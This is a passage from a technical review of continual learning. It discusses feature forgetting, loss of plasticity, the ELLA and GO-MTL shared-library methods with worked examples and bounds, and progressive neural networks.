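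They explain this by proposing that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, and that similarity depends on how the network represents the tasks. Training a network only to separate deer from dogs doesn't push it to represent animals and vehicles differently. It therefore represents all new images as fairly similar to the old ones, and the less similar new images cause more forgetting. A network that has learned to separate animals from vehicles represents them differently enough that learning classes of one kind causes much less forgetting of the other.

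Two further experiments support this. In the first, the network trained on two classes plus a third category, "other", containing images from the remaining classes. This encouraged it to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it later forgot less. In the second, the researchers blended the images and labels of the first task with those of a dissimilar second task. As they increased the share of the second task, forgetting rose and then fell.

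A library's designer therefore can't judge the risk of interference from the tasks alone, because a network that has never had to distinguish cats from lorries may represent them with similar features, even though they seem very different to a person.

### How much do the features forget?

*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have no settled definition of feature forgetting. Different measures of it can give sharply different results. Davari and colleagues repeated the split CIFAR-10 experiment with probes. After the second task, the ResNet's accuracy on the first task had fallen from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on the highest block had fallen by only 5.7 points. The table compares the probe results with the CKA scores from the earlier study.

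| Block of the ResNet | CKA | Probe accuracy before task 2 (%) | Probe accuracy after task 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.97 | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 80.1 | 79.0 |
| 6 (highest) | 0.22 | 85.8 | 80.1 |

Measured by CKA, the fifth block's features have changed almost completely, yet a probe on them loses about one point. CKA stays the same when features are rotated but changes when they are stretched unevenly. For example, if two uncorrelated features have equal spread and the second is multiplied by 10, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.71, but a new readout can give exactly the same answers by dividing one coefficient by 10. CKA therefore measures how much the features have changed, which is a poor guide to how much useful information they have lost.

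Longer sequences gave a similar result. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes, accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe still reached 64.8%. With replay of 20 stored images per class, accuracy was 61.3% and probe accuracy was 76.0%. Replay's advantage over doing nothing about forgetting was therefore about 40 percentage points in ordinary accuracy, but about 11 in probe accuracy.

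Davari and colleagues concluded that features often survive well enough for a quick repair. They trained a network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes images of different classes apart. After the ten tasks, they averaged the feature vectors of five images from each old class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. Accuracy on the first task was 48.0%, close to the 52.1% that replay reached with the same number of stored images, though the network had never trained on the five images.

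Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, tested the features on new tasks instead of old ones. At various points in a sequence of tasks, they copied the network, trained the copy on a small sample from a task outside the sequence and measured its accuracy. Accuracy kept improving as the network learned more tasks, so they too saw no catastrophic loss. But networks trained on all the tasks jointly improved faster, and the gap widened with the number of tasks.

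Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that the reassuring results come from the choice of comparison. Before a network learns a task, its readout for that task performs at chance, but a probe can already do well because earlier tasks have supplied useful features. Learning the task therefore raises the probe's accuracy by less, which leaves a smaller gain to lose afterwards.

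Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a task has five classes. Training on it raises ordinary accuracy from 20% to 85%, and later tasks bring it down to 25%. Probe accuracy rises from 70% to 85% and then falls to 71%. The ordinary loss is 60 points and the probe's is only 14, which makes the features look robust. But the network gained 65 points on the first measure and 15 on the second, so it lost 92% of the gain on one and 93% on the other. Hess and colleagues call this share relative forgetting. If P(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, then after n further tasks

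relative forgetting = (P(j,j) − P(j+n,j)) / (P(j,j) − P(j−1,j))

In one experiment, networks learned 19 tasks of five classes each from the MiniImageNet image collection. For most tasks, later training wiped out nearly all of the gain, in both the features and the answers, but the features from the first few tasks seemed to last.

To find out why, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, then probed both networks on that task to measure how much of what a probe recovers came from training on it. They did this for each of the first nine tasks. Just after learning a task, the network that had trained on it was 12 to 23 points ahead. By the end of the sequence, its lead had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, mostly within the margin of error. For the first task, the lead fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. The features that seemed to last were ones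 the network also learned from later tasks.

The two sides measured different things. Davari and colleagues measured how well a network could still do an old task with a refitted readout, and found that it often did quite well. Hess and colleagues found that very little of that ability came from having learned the old task. The experiment of Ramasesh and colleagues can't show how much did, because it used an untrained network for comparison rather than one trained only on the second task. Relative forgetting is a weak measure when a task adds only a point or two to probe accuracy, because the ratio then depends on tiny differences. The experiment with the missing task avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence.

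A more recent study by Trivedi and Melwani (2026), *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, leaves the same question open. They trained a ResNet on ten tasks from CIFAR-100 without any protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell to zero, and training a new readout on the frozen network brought it back to 41.5%. They conclude that the knowledge is still in the network and has only become inaccessible. But the study has no comparison network that never trained on the first task, so training on the nine later tasks might explain most of the recovery. The share of the original accuracy recovered is also uncertain. They report 76%, based on an original accuracy of 54.8%, but elsewhere they give the original accuracy as 63.0%, which would make the share 66%.

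One of their negative results is relevant to libraries made of parameter directions. They saved the change in the weights from training on a task, and later added multiples of it to the final network. No version they tried restored performance on the old task. A direction that worked from one starting point may not work after the other weights have changed.

Zhang and colleagues show how task-specific features fade. They made artificial tasks with known underlying features, using one set of features for odd-numbered tasks and another for even-numbered ones. The network's first-layer units moved towards the first set during odd tasks and away from it during even ones. Their similarity to the true features levelled off at about 0.8, because training on tasks that didn't use those features undid part of the progress. The same pattern occurs in a shared library. Regular use largely maintains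 its general features, so the features that need protection are those that only a few tasks use.

### Do features that last also help new tasks?

In *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that features that retain more information about old tasks also tend to work better for new ones. Limiting forgetting may therefore be useful even when future tasks matter most. Some earlier studies had found the opposite, which Chen and colleagues attribute to how those studies measured forward transfer. They measured accuracy on a new task after the continual learner had trained on it under restrictions meant to protect old tasks. A low score could reflect these restrictions even if the features were good.

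Chen and colleagues therefore separated the two. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the features and trained a linear readout on some of the new task's images, usually 5, 10, 20 or 100 per class. They tested the readout, discarded it and continued normal training. They compared several methods on five kinds of image sequence, the longest with 100 tasks, and ran each comparison five times.

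Among networks that started from random weights, those that forgot less transferred better, regardless of the number of images per class. Two methods that rehearse all the old data led to the least forgetting and the best transfer. Among pretrained networks, the one exception came from a method that trains each new readout first and then the whole network, much as Ramasesh and colleagues had done. Networks trained this way forgot more of the task sequence than those trained with rehearsal, but they transferred better. They also kept more of their accuracy on ImageNet, the large photo collection used for pretraining, so Chen and colleagues count this as another case where retained knowledge helps.

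This is a correlation, and the two winning methods had another advantage. A network that sees old and new classes together can learn features that tell them apart, which would help with new tasks even if forgetting did not matter. To remove this advantage, Hess and colleagues trained a network on one task after another in the ordinary way, but saved a copy after each task and gave a probe the features from all the copies together. This removed the forgetting without changing the training.

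Hess and colleagues tested the result on a task the network had never trained on. Excluding the first task, where the two are identical, the saved copies improved accuracy by 27.4% and the ordinary network by 9.3%. Forgetting therefore slows the growth of generally useful features. The copies also give the probe many more features, but the conclusion held when the researchers compressed them to control for this.

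A method that reduces forgetting won't necessarily speed up that growth. The table shows how much probe accuracy on the unseen task rose over the whole sequence, compared with an untrained network. The standard errors are about 2 points.

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Gain on the unseen task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | It doesn't | 24.9 |
| Replay | Rehearses 20 stored images per class | 24.7 |
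| Memory Aware Synapses | Penalises changes to important weights | 25.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Penalises changes to the old readouts' answers | 32.1 |
| PackNet | Reserves weights for each task | 19.5 |
| Saved copies | Keeps every earlier version of the network | 36.5 |

Replay and the weight penalty reduced relative forgetting in the features but barely helped on the unseen task. Hess and colleagues suggest this is because both methods also learned less from each task. Zhang and colleagues found that replay and elastic weight consolidation greatly improved accuracy on old tasks but did little for new ones. PackNet forgot nothing, but its features were the least useful on other tasks, probably because it fitted them so closely to single tasks. Learning without Forgetting, which lets the weights change as long as the network's answers stay similar, came closest to the saved copies.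 On this evidence, a library gains most when training preserves what its features can do but still lets them improve.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), with tasks made from ImageNet and with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They found this loss of plasticity across a wide range of networks and training methods.

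Training can leave a network with fewer usable features. A common kind of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If training changes the weights so much that the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero and is called dormant. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect on the network's answers, so the gradient for those weights is zero, and gradient descent can't make the unit active again as long as its inputs stay the same. In a layer of 100 units, 40 dormant ones leave only 60 features for new tasks to use.

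Features can also become redundant while their units remain active. If ten units all respond to the same edge, a readout can do no more with them than with one. The rank of the features, which is the number of independent directions among them, is then lower than the number of units. When the rank shrinks, the readout for a new task has fewer distinct features to combine, even if the number of units stays the same.

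Loss of plasticity and forgetting may share a cause. In 1986 the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed, as quoted in lecture slides from the University of Alberta, that gradient descent tends to change features that are already useful and rarely builds new ones from unused units. Changing the useful features damages performance on old tasks, while the unused units stay idle. Lee and colleagues saw this reuse in their student networks, where training adapted a specialised unit to a new task although an idle one was available.

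Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation, which trains the network in the usual way but keeps resetting a small fraction of the less-used units to new random weights. Random weights provide the variety from which gradient descent develops useful features, but most networks have them only at the start of training. In their experiments, only methods that kept adding such variety maintained plasticity indefinitely, and they conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough for lasting learning.

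Later methods differ mainly in what they reset and when. In *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Farias and Jozefiak (2025) reset a unit when the evidence suggests it has practically stopped firing. They report that this method outperforms competing methods on a range of problems and network types, and that it is less sensitive to its one setting. In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2026) propose resetting individual weights rather than whole units. This allows finer repairs, since a useful unit can have some useless connections.

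### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer who co-authored the continual backpropagation work, thinks that much the same ideas can solve forgetting. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. In his proposal, the network learns a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. It also keeps generating new random units, as in continual backpropagation, and training develops the ones that prove useful.

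The evidence doesn't yet support so strong a claim. Continual backpropagation addresses the ability to learn new tasks, and a network can keep that ability while forgetting every old task. Resetting units could even make forgetting worse, because a rule that resets little-used units might delete a feature that looks useless only while the task that needs it is absent. In Zhang and colleagues' alternating tasks, half of the true features were unused during any given task and useful again in the next.

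The step sizes are the part meant to protect old knowledge. Elastic weight consolidation also assigns one number to each weight and, as the previous section explained, protects old tasks poorly for that reason. Learned step sizes may still work better than its fixed formula, because the network could learn to arrange its features so that each weight matters to few tasks. Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, seems to expect something like this, since he doubts that the method would work on an existing model and says that a network would have to learn with it from the beginning.

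Utility-based perturbed gradient descent (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2024), as described in the University of Alberta slides, combines protection and renewal in one rule. It estimates how useful each weight is, shields the useful ones from change and adds random noise to the rest. Whether it protects old tasks in the long run depends on whether its estimate of usefulness still counts tasks the network hasn't seen for a long time.

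Sutton hopes to achieve the full combination in the next couple of years, and the interview describes no experiment on forgetting. He argues that the world is far too complex for any learner to model completely, so a learner should keep adjusting to the part it is currently in. This aim differs from that of most work on continual learning, because a learner could adjust very well and still fail a test on its first task.

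## How does a library of shared components work?

An ordinarily trained network keeps no record of what its old tasks require, so training on a new task can change any shared feature. A library can keep such a record. The Efficient Lifelong Learning Algorithm, or ELLA (Ruvolo and Eaton, 2013), builds a library for linear models, which are simple enough to work through by hand, and learns tasks one at a time. Its forerunner GO-MTL, from *Learning Task Grouping and Overlap in Multi-Task Learning* (Kumar and Daumé, 2012), uses the same kind of library but trains on all tasks at once.

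### Shared columns and private coefficients

One of the benchmarks for both methods contains exam results from 139 London schools. Each school is a task, and the aim is to predict its students' scores. A linear model for one school has 27 parameters, which say how much each piece of information about a student, the school or the exam year adds to the predicted score. Call this list of parameters θ. In GO-MTL and ELLA,

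θ = L·s

L is the library, a table with d rows (one for each parameter) and k columns. Each column is a complete set of parameters, like the model for an imaginary task. The list s contains the task's k coefficients, one for each column. For example, if s = (2, 0, −0.5), θ is twice the first column minus half the third.

The library is a shared basis. A linear model's output for an input x is x·θ, which equals s1 times (x·column 1) plus s2 times (x·column 2) and so on, so each column acts as a feature and s is the readout. The library also saves space. With five columns, the 139 schools would need 135 numbers for the library and 695 coefficients, compared with 3,753 parameters for separate models.

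Both methods encourage sparse (mostly zero) coefficients, so two tasks can affect each other only through the columns they both use. Kumar and Daumé tested this on 30 artificial tasks built from four columns. Ten tasks used columns 1 and 2, ten used columns 2 and 3, and ten used columns 3 and 4. Given five columns, GO-MTL left the fifth unused and recovered most of the true pattern, although a few tasks in the middle group had nonzero coefficients on extra columns.

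Two tasks can share a column even if their correct answers are opposite. If one task's parameters are θ and the other's are −θ, a single column can represent both, with coefficients of 1 and −1. A method that groups tasks by the distance between their parameters would put these two in different groups and miss the connection.

### The objective

ELLA looks for the library and coefficients that minimise

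average over tasks of [mean loss on the task's examples + μ × (|s1| + … + |sk|)] + λ × (sum of the squared entries of L)

The loss measures how badly L·s predicts the task's answers. For regression (predicting a number) it is the squared error, and for classification it is the log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers most.

The setting μ controls how sparse each task's coefficients are. It weights a penalty on the sum of their sizes, so a larger μ sets more of them to zero. Penalising the number of nonzero coefficients would be more direct, but the sum is much easier to minimise and has a similar effect.

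The setting λ keeps the entries of the library small. Without it, the sparsity penalty would be useless, because doubling L and halving s leaves θ unchanged but halves the penalty. Repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero.

The number of columns, k, is chosen in advance. Having too few forces tasks with little in common to share columns, which can cause negative transfer, while having very many means that tasks need not share any. In Kumar and Daumé's experiments, accuracy improved as k rose from 1 and then levelled off, and a stronger sparsity penalty could offset the harm from too many columns.

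GO-MTL alternates between optimizing the library L and the coefficients, because the best choice of each depends on the other. It first fits every task alone and takes the k directions that capture most of the variation among the fitted parameters as its initial library. It then finds the best coefficients for that library, then the best library for those coefficients, and repeats these two steps until both barely change. The result is a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall. Every round uses the data of all tasks, so GO-MTL is a form of joint training.

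### Learning without the old data

ELLA makes two changes so that it can learn tasks in sequence. The first is to replace each task's data with a summary. The summary contains θ, the best parameters for the task on its own, and a d-by-d table D, which says how quickly the task's loss rises as the parameters move away from θ in each direction. The harm that the library does to a task is then approximately

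(θ − L·s)ᵀ × D × (θ − L·s)

This is a squared distance between the task's own parameters and the library's version of them, with more weight on the directions that matter more to the task. The approximation is exact for linear regression with squared error.

In linear regression, D is proportional to the full Fisher information, which protected old tasks well in Hiratani's model.

ELLA's other change is to leave a task's coefficients alone after computing them, unless more data for that task arrives. For each new task, it does the following:

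1. Fit the task alone, which gives θ and D.
2. Hold L fixed and find the s that minimises the distance above plus the sparsity penalty.
3. Add the task's contribution to two running sums, A and b.
4. Hold all coefficients fixed and compute the L that minimises the objective over every task so far.

Before finding s, ELLA also gives any unused column, whose entries have all gone to zero, new starting values. These can be random numbers or the θ of some task. The running sums are

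A ← A + (s·sᵀ) ⊗ D

b ← b + s ⊗ (D·θ)

where ⊗ multiplies each entry on its left by the whole table or list on its right. With the columns of L stacked into one long list, and T tasks so far, the new library is

L = (A/T + λI)⁻¹ × b/T

where I is the identity matrix. The sums contain everything about the old tasks that the update needs, so its cost doesn't grow with the number of tasks. If new data for an old task arrives, ELLA subtracts that task's old contribution, refits it and adds the new one. This case does require either the task's earlier data or a way of fitting it that can absorb new examples as they come.

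### An example with one column

Suppose there are two parameters, one library column and no penalties, and all directions matter equally, so the distance is an ordinary squared distance. Then A is the sum of the squared coefficients, b is the sum of each coefficient times its task's θ, and L = b/A.

Task 1 has θ = (1, 0). The library becomes L = (1, 0), which fits the task perfectly with a coefficient of 1. Task 2 has θ = (0.8, 0.6). The closest multiple of (1, 0) is (0.8, 0), so the coefficient is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.6² = 0.36.

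ELLA now updates the library. The sums are A = 1² + 0.8² = 1.64 and b = (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.64, 0.48), so L = (1, 0.293). Task 1's coefficient is still 1, so its parameters change from (1, 0) to (1, 0.293). Task 2's parameters become 0.8 × L = (0.8, 0.234).

| Stage | Squared error on task 1 | Squared error on task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the library update | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
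| After the library update | 0.086 | 0.134 | 0.220 |
| Best single column, with both coefficients refitted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Two columns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The update lowers the total error but raises the error on task 1, so the model has partly forgotten that task even though the task's coefficient hasn't changed. Repeating both steps until nothing changes, as GO-MTL does, would turn the column to point halfway between the two tasks and reduce the total error to 0.2. Computing each coefficient only once leaves it at 0.220.

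A second column removes the conflict. If it equals (0.8, 0.6), task 2 can use only that column while task 1 keeps the original. But the two tasks then share nothing, and the library is a pair of separate models. The error bounds for sparse libraries in *Sparse coding for multitask and transfer learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2012) likewise show no benefit from sharing when there are fewer tasks than columns, because each task could have columns to itself.

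### How later tasks can improve earlier ones

The example treats (1, 0) as the correct parameters for task 1, so any change to them does harm. In practice, θ is an estimate from limited and noisy data, and changing it can improve it.

Suppose instead that the correct parameters for both tasks are (1, 0), but noise in the data makes task 1's estimate (1, 0.3) and task 2's (1, −0.3). Both estimates have a squared error of 0.09. ELLA first sets the library L to (1, 0.3). Task 2's coefficient is then 0.835, and the update moves L to about (1.08, 0.03). Task 1's error falls to 0.007 and task 2's to 0.010. Task 1 has improved without any new data of its own, which is positive backward transfer.

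This works because the two estimates err in opposite directions, so combining them in one column cancels much of the noise. If both had erred the same way, the error would have stayed in the library. In both examples, the update pulls task 1's parameters away from the values that best fit its own data. Whether this is forgetting or improvement depends on whether the tasks really differ or only seem to because of noise, which ELLA can't measure directly.

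### When sharing saves data

The same balance between noise and real differences determines whether a library helps a new task. Suppose a task's answers are θ·x plus random noise with variance σ², and that its n inputs are fixed and evenly spread, so that they vary equally in every direction. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model, then estimates each parameter with a variance of σ²/n. For d parameters, these errors add up to an expected error of

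σ²d/n

above the unavoidable noise. This is a textbook result, which appears in lecture notes by Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, and Loureiro (2025), in *Statistical Learning II*.

With a fixed library, the learner only has to estimate k coefficients, which lowers the noise error to σ²k/n. But it can't represent any part of θ that lies outside the library's subspace. If r is the length of that part, the total error is

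σ²k/n + r²

Sharing therefore gives a lower error if r² is less than σ²(d − k)/n. With σ² = 1, n = 100, d = 50 and k = 5, fitting the task alone gives an error of 50/100 = 0.5. Using the library gives an error of 5/100 + r² = 0.05 + r², which is lower only if r² is below 0.45.

With 1,000 examples, the limit falls to 0.045, so a library that helps a task with little data may hold back the same task once it has plenty. More noise, by contrast, makes sharing more attractive. Adding columns can reduce r², but each one adds a coefficient to estimate.

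ELLA gets this saving even though it starts by fitting all d parameters, because its second step discards the part of the estimate that lies outside the library. If the library suits the task, that part is mostly noise. The formula assumes that the library is given in advance, but a library learned from earlier tasks contains some of their noise, so the true limit on r² is somewhat stricter.

Kumar and Daumé's results fit this pattern. In one experiment, 190 people rated how likely they were to buy each of 20 computers, from 0 to 10. Each person was a task, with 14 parameters and only 15 training examples. GO-MTL reduced the root mean square error from 2.70 for separate models to 1.76. On the London schools, with 27 parameters and about 65 training examples per school, it reduced the error only from 10.67 to 10.04, a difference that was not statistically significant. The people may also have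 been more alike than the schools, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation.

### How well ELLA works

Ruvolo and Eaton compared ELLA with GO-MTL and with separate models on four collections of tasks. Two collections, the London schools and 100 artificial tasks built from six library columns, involve predicting a number. The other two involve classification, either to detect land mines in radar data from 29 regions or to recognise three facial movements in photographs of seven people (21 tasks). Ruvolo and Eaton scored the classifiers by the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

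| Tasks | GO-MTL's result | ELLA (% of GO-MTL's accuracy) | Separate models (% of GO-MTL's accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mines | score of 0.780 | 99.73 ± 0.7 | 97.97 ± 1.5 |
| Faces | score of 0.658 | 99.37 ± 3.1 | 97.34 ± 3.9 |
| Artificial tasks | error of 1.084 | 97.74 ± 2.7 | 92.91 ± 1.5 |
| Schools | error of 10.10 | 98.90 ± 1.5 | 97.20 ± 0.4 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. ELLA closed between 61% and 87% of the gap between separate models and GO-MTL. The comparison was slightly unfair to ELLA, because Ruvolo and Eaton tuned it using only training data but tuned the other methods to give the best test results.

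However, the gap was small. On the schools data, the typical error was about 10.2 for ELLA and 10.4 for separate models. On the faces data, the spreads were larger than the difference between the methods, so this result is weak evidence that sharing helped.

The artificial tasks allow a rough check of the formula for noise error. Each had 13 parameters, 50 training examples and noise with a variance of 1. The formula predicts a typical error of √(1 + 13/50) ≈ 1.12 for separate models and √(1 + 6/50) ≈ 1.06 for a perfect library with six columns. The actual errors were about 1.16 for separate models, 1.11 for ELLA and 1.08 for GO-MTL. These errors are slightly higher than predicted, as expected, since the inputs were random and the methods had to learn the library, but the advantage of sharing is about as large as predicted.

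ELLA's clearest advantage over GO-MTL was speed. It learned each collection at least 1,350 times faster. For the schools, training took about a quarter of a second instead of 715 seconds. Training separate models was faster still, because ELLA starts by fitting a separate model for each task.

Ruvolo and Eaton tested for backward transfer by measuring how each task's accuracy changed between when ELLA learned it and the end of the sequence. In all four collections, accuracy usually rose, most of all for the earliest tasks. Few tasks got worse. Since ELLA doesn't revisit old coefficients, all of this change came from updates to the library.

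Part of the rise may be recovery from a bad start. ELLA learns the earliest tasks with a library trained on almost no data, so it may represent them worse than separate models would. ELLA's lead over separate models at the end is better evidence that sharing helped overall.

### What the proofs guarantee

Ruvolo and Eaton proved three results about what happens as the number of tasks, T, grows. They assume that each task's pair (θ, D) is drawn independently from one fixed distribution with bounded values, and that there is always a single best choice of sparse coefficients.

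The library changes less with each new task, by an amount of order 1/T. A new task is only one of T in the average, and the λ penalty prevents a small change in that average from moving the best library very far.

Computing each coefficient only once also becomes harmless, because the objective converges to the same value with the old coefficients as with refitted ones. In the two-task example, refitting would still have reduced the total error by about a tenth.

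Finally, the library approaches the set of libraries for which no small change would reduce the expected loss on a new task from the same distribution. A library in this set is not necessarily the best possible one.

These are guarantees about averages, so they don't protect any particular task. A task that differs from most others can lose accuracy if the library improves for the rest.

As the library becomes more stable, it also becomes less plastic. Suppose that in the one-column example 99 tasks have θ = (1, 0), and the hundredth has θ = (0.8, 0.6). The library moves only from (1, 0) to (1, 0.005). The old tasks' error hardly rises, but the new task's error falls only from 0.36 to 0.355. When (0.8, 0.6) was the second task, the same update reduced its error to 0.134.

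If all tasks come from one distribution, this is the right behaviour, because an unusual task is weak evidence about future ones. But if the world has changed and all future tasks will resemble the new one, the library adapts far too slowly. A spare column would solve the problem, but ELLA's number of columns is fixed, and Ruvolo and Eaton leave adjusting it automatically to future work. Their experiments don't test this weakness, since they presented the tasks in random order.

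A follow-up paper, *Online Multi-Task Learning via Sparse Dictionary Optimization* (Ruvolo and Eaton, 2014), tested an update that needs less computation and also readjusts old tasks' coefficients. It did better than the original on the land mines but worse on the artificial tasks. On the schools, average accuracy declined as the number of tasks grew. The new update used one averaged version of D for all the tasks that share a column, and the schools' inputs differ too much for an average to describe them. Protecting old tasks therefore depends on knowing which directions matter to each of them. Results on the schools improved when Ruvolo and Eaton combined the new update with a second one and skipped the new one whenever it made the objective worse.

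### Extending the library only when it fails

Another approach avoids the conflict between old and new tasks by never changing a column once it is in the library. *Efficient Representations for Life-Long Learning and Autoencoding* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2014) analyses such a method for linear classifiers. For each new task, the learner first tries to reach the target error using only the existing columns. If it succeeds, it stores the coefficients. If it fails, it learns the task from scratch, to a lower error than the target, and adds the result as a new column. The learner keeps no old data, and old tasks can't lose accuracy because their columns and coefficients never change.

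The higher accuracy is needed because small errors in the columns can combine into large ones. Balcan and colleagues give an example in which two columns are each within about 6 degrees of the correct direction, yet the plane they span is at right angles to the correct plane. This can happen when the correct directions are close together, because small errors then determine how the plane tilts. Their method adds a column only when the new task is clearly outside the existing library, and they prove that the errors then only add up.

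They could then calculate how many training examples the learner needs in total. Suppose there are m tasks whose parameters lie in a subspace of k dimensions, and the learner must reach an error rate of ε on every task. Suppose also that the labels contain no noise and the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. Cao, Liu and Vempala later improved the bound for much the same method in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations* (2021). The numbers in the table are for d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, and they show only orders of magnitude because they ignore constants and logarithms.

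| Method | Examples needed | 100 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | dm/ε | 1 million | 100 million |
| Library, Balcan and colleagues | dk²/ε² + km/ε | 10 million | 11 million |
| Library, Cao and colleagues | dk^1.5/ε + km/ε | 0.3 million | 1.3 million |

In both library bounds, the first term is the number of examples needed to build the library, which happens only once, however many tasks follow. After that, each task needs k/ε examples instead of d/ε. With only 100 tasks, the older bound doesn't guarantee any saving, because there are too few tasks to make up for the examples used to build the library.

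Cao and colleagues also proved that no lifelong learner can do essentially better than their bound if it learns individual tasks through a standard black-box procedure. They added a step that compresses the library to at most 2k columns without using any data. Unlike the basic method, this step changes the space that old tasks rely on, but only within a set tolerance.

The number of tasks needed to build a useful library is less clear when the library is sparse and the tasks are drawn at random. Maurer and colleagues' bound for new tasks is useful only when the number of earlier tasks is much larger than the square of the number of columns, which means well over 100 tasks for a library of 10 columns. They suspect that the square is an artefact of their proof. More examples per task can't replace more tasks, because an unrepresentative set of tasks gives a misleading library even if the learner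 knows each task well.

*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) extended the approach to noisy data and to libraries of any form, including deep networks. Its learner also tests the existing library on each new task. If the library fails, the learner retrains it jointly on stored data from every task where the library has failed. In the linear case, the number of failures is at most about k, up to a logarithmic factor, and doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

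In one experiment, a network with 11 million parameters learned 50 tasks made from CIFAR-10 photographs, each of which required it to separate one class from five others. On average, it retrained its features only 8 times. However, the tasks recombined the same ten classes, so the first few probably covered most of what the later ones needed. The guarantee for each task also applies only to the library as it was when the learner finished that task. Keeping old tasks intact would therefore mean storing every version of the library, or about 8 networks instead of 50 in this experiment.

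It is hard to test whether the library fits a new task, because poor predictions may come from noise rather than from the task lying outside the library. Wang and colleagues assume that the learner knows how noisy each task is. They prove that without this knowledge, no test using fewer than about √d examples can reliably distinguish even a very bad library from a perfect one. A learner that doesn't know the noise level therefore can't tell from a few examples whether r² is small enough for sharing to do better. This matters most for tasks with little data, which have the most to gain from a good library.

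### The limits of ELLA

ELLA works with models that are linear in their inputs, including logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Its library can combine those inputs but can't create new nonlinear features from them. For the photographs of faces, Ruvolo and Eaton had to run each picture through a fixed set of image filters and reduce the output to 100 numbers before ELLA could use it.

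It also needs the task identity at test time to select the right coefficients. This requirement is easy to meet when each task is a particular school or region.

The most serious obstacle to using ELLA on large models is the running sum A, which has dk rows and dk columns. For the schools, with 27 parameters and 10 library columns, A has 72,900 entries. With a million parameters and the same number of library columns, it would have 100 trillion. Even with Ruvolo and Eaton's shortcut, the time for each update grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Library methods for deep networks and shared LoRA subspaces in pretrained models therefore need to use less memory and computation to record what each old task depends on.

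## How can a deep network reuse old features without overwriting them?

ELLA's way of protecting old tasks takes too much memory for a deep network. For networks trained largely from scratch, researchers have tried four kinds of protection that need less memory: freezing old features and adding new ones, generating each task's weights from a shared store, assembling networks from reusable modules, and keeping updates out of the directions that old tasks use.

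### Freezing old features and adding new ones

The most direct solution is never to change an old feature. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, train an ordinary network on task 1 and then freeze all its weights. For task 2 they add a second network, or column, with random weights. Each of its layers reads the features below it in its own column and also those in the old column. For task k,

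layer i of column k = f(W × layer i−1 of column k + U1 × layer i−1 of column 1 + … + Uk−1 × layer i−1 of column k−1)

where f sets negative values to zero. Training changes only W and the U's. The new column can use an old feature by giving it a large weight in U, or ignore it by giving it a weight near zero. Nothing flows from new columns to old ones, so the answers on old tasks stay exactly the same.

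Rusu and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on altered versions of Pong, on Atari games and on 3D mazes. They measured the average score over all of training as a percentage of a fresh network's score. The table gives medians because a few extreme results distort the means.

| Method | Pong variants | Atari games | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh network | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Old network, retraining only the output layer | 7 | 21 | 85 |
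| Old network, retraining everything | 160 | 110 | 112 |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 131 | 95 | 108 |
| Progressive network, two columns | 169 | 112 | 115 |
| Progressive network, three columns | 183 | 111 | – |
| Progressive network, four columns | – | 116 | – |

The random column shows how much of the gain comes from size alone. On the Pong variants it accounts for 31 of the 69 points gained with two columns, and on the mazes for 8 of 15. On Atari it doesn't help, so the gain there comes from learned features. Retraining the whole old network works almost as well for the new game, but it overwrites the features learned for the old one. All these figures average the best three of 25 runs, so typical runs would have done worse. Freezing also doesn't rule out negative transfer, which occurred in 2 of the 12 Atari games.

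The main drawback is how fast the network grows. If the connections between two columns take about as much memory as those within one, K tasks need 1 + 2 + … + K = K(K+1)/2 sets of connections. Ten tasks need 55 sets and 100 tasks need 5,050, whereas separate models need 10 and 100. Rusu and colleagues found that networks with more columns used a smaller share of their features, so pruning could probably remove many connections. The network must also be told the task at test time to choose a column, and old tasks can never benefit from later learning.

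### Generating each task's filters from a shared store

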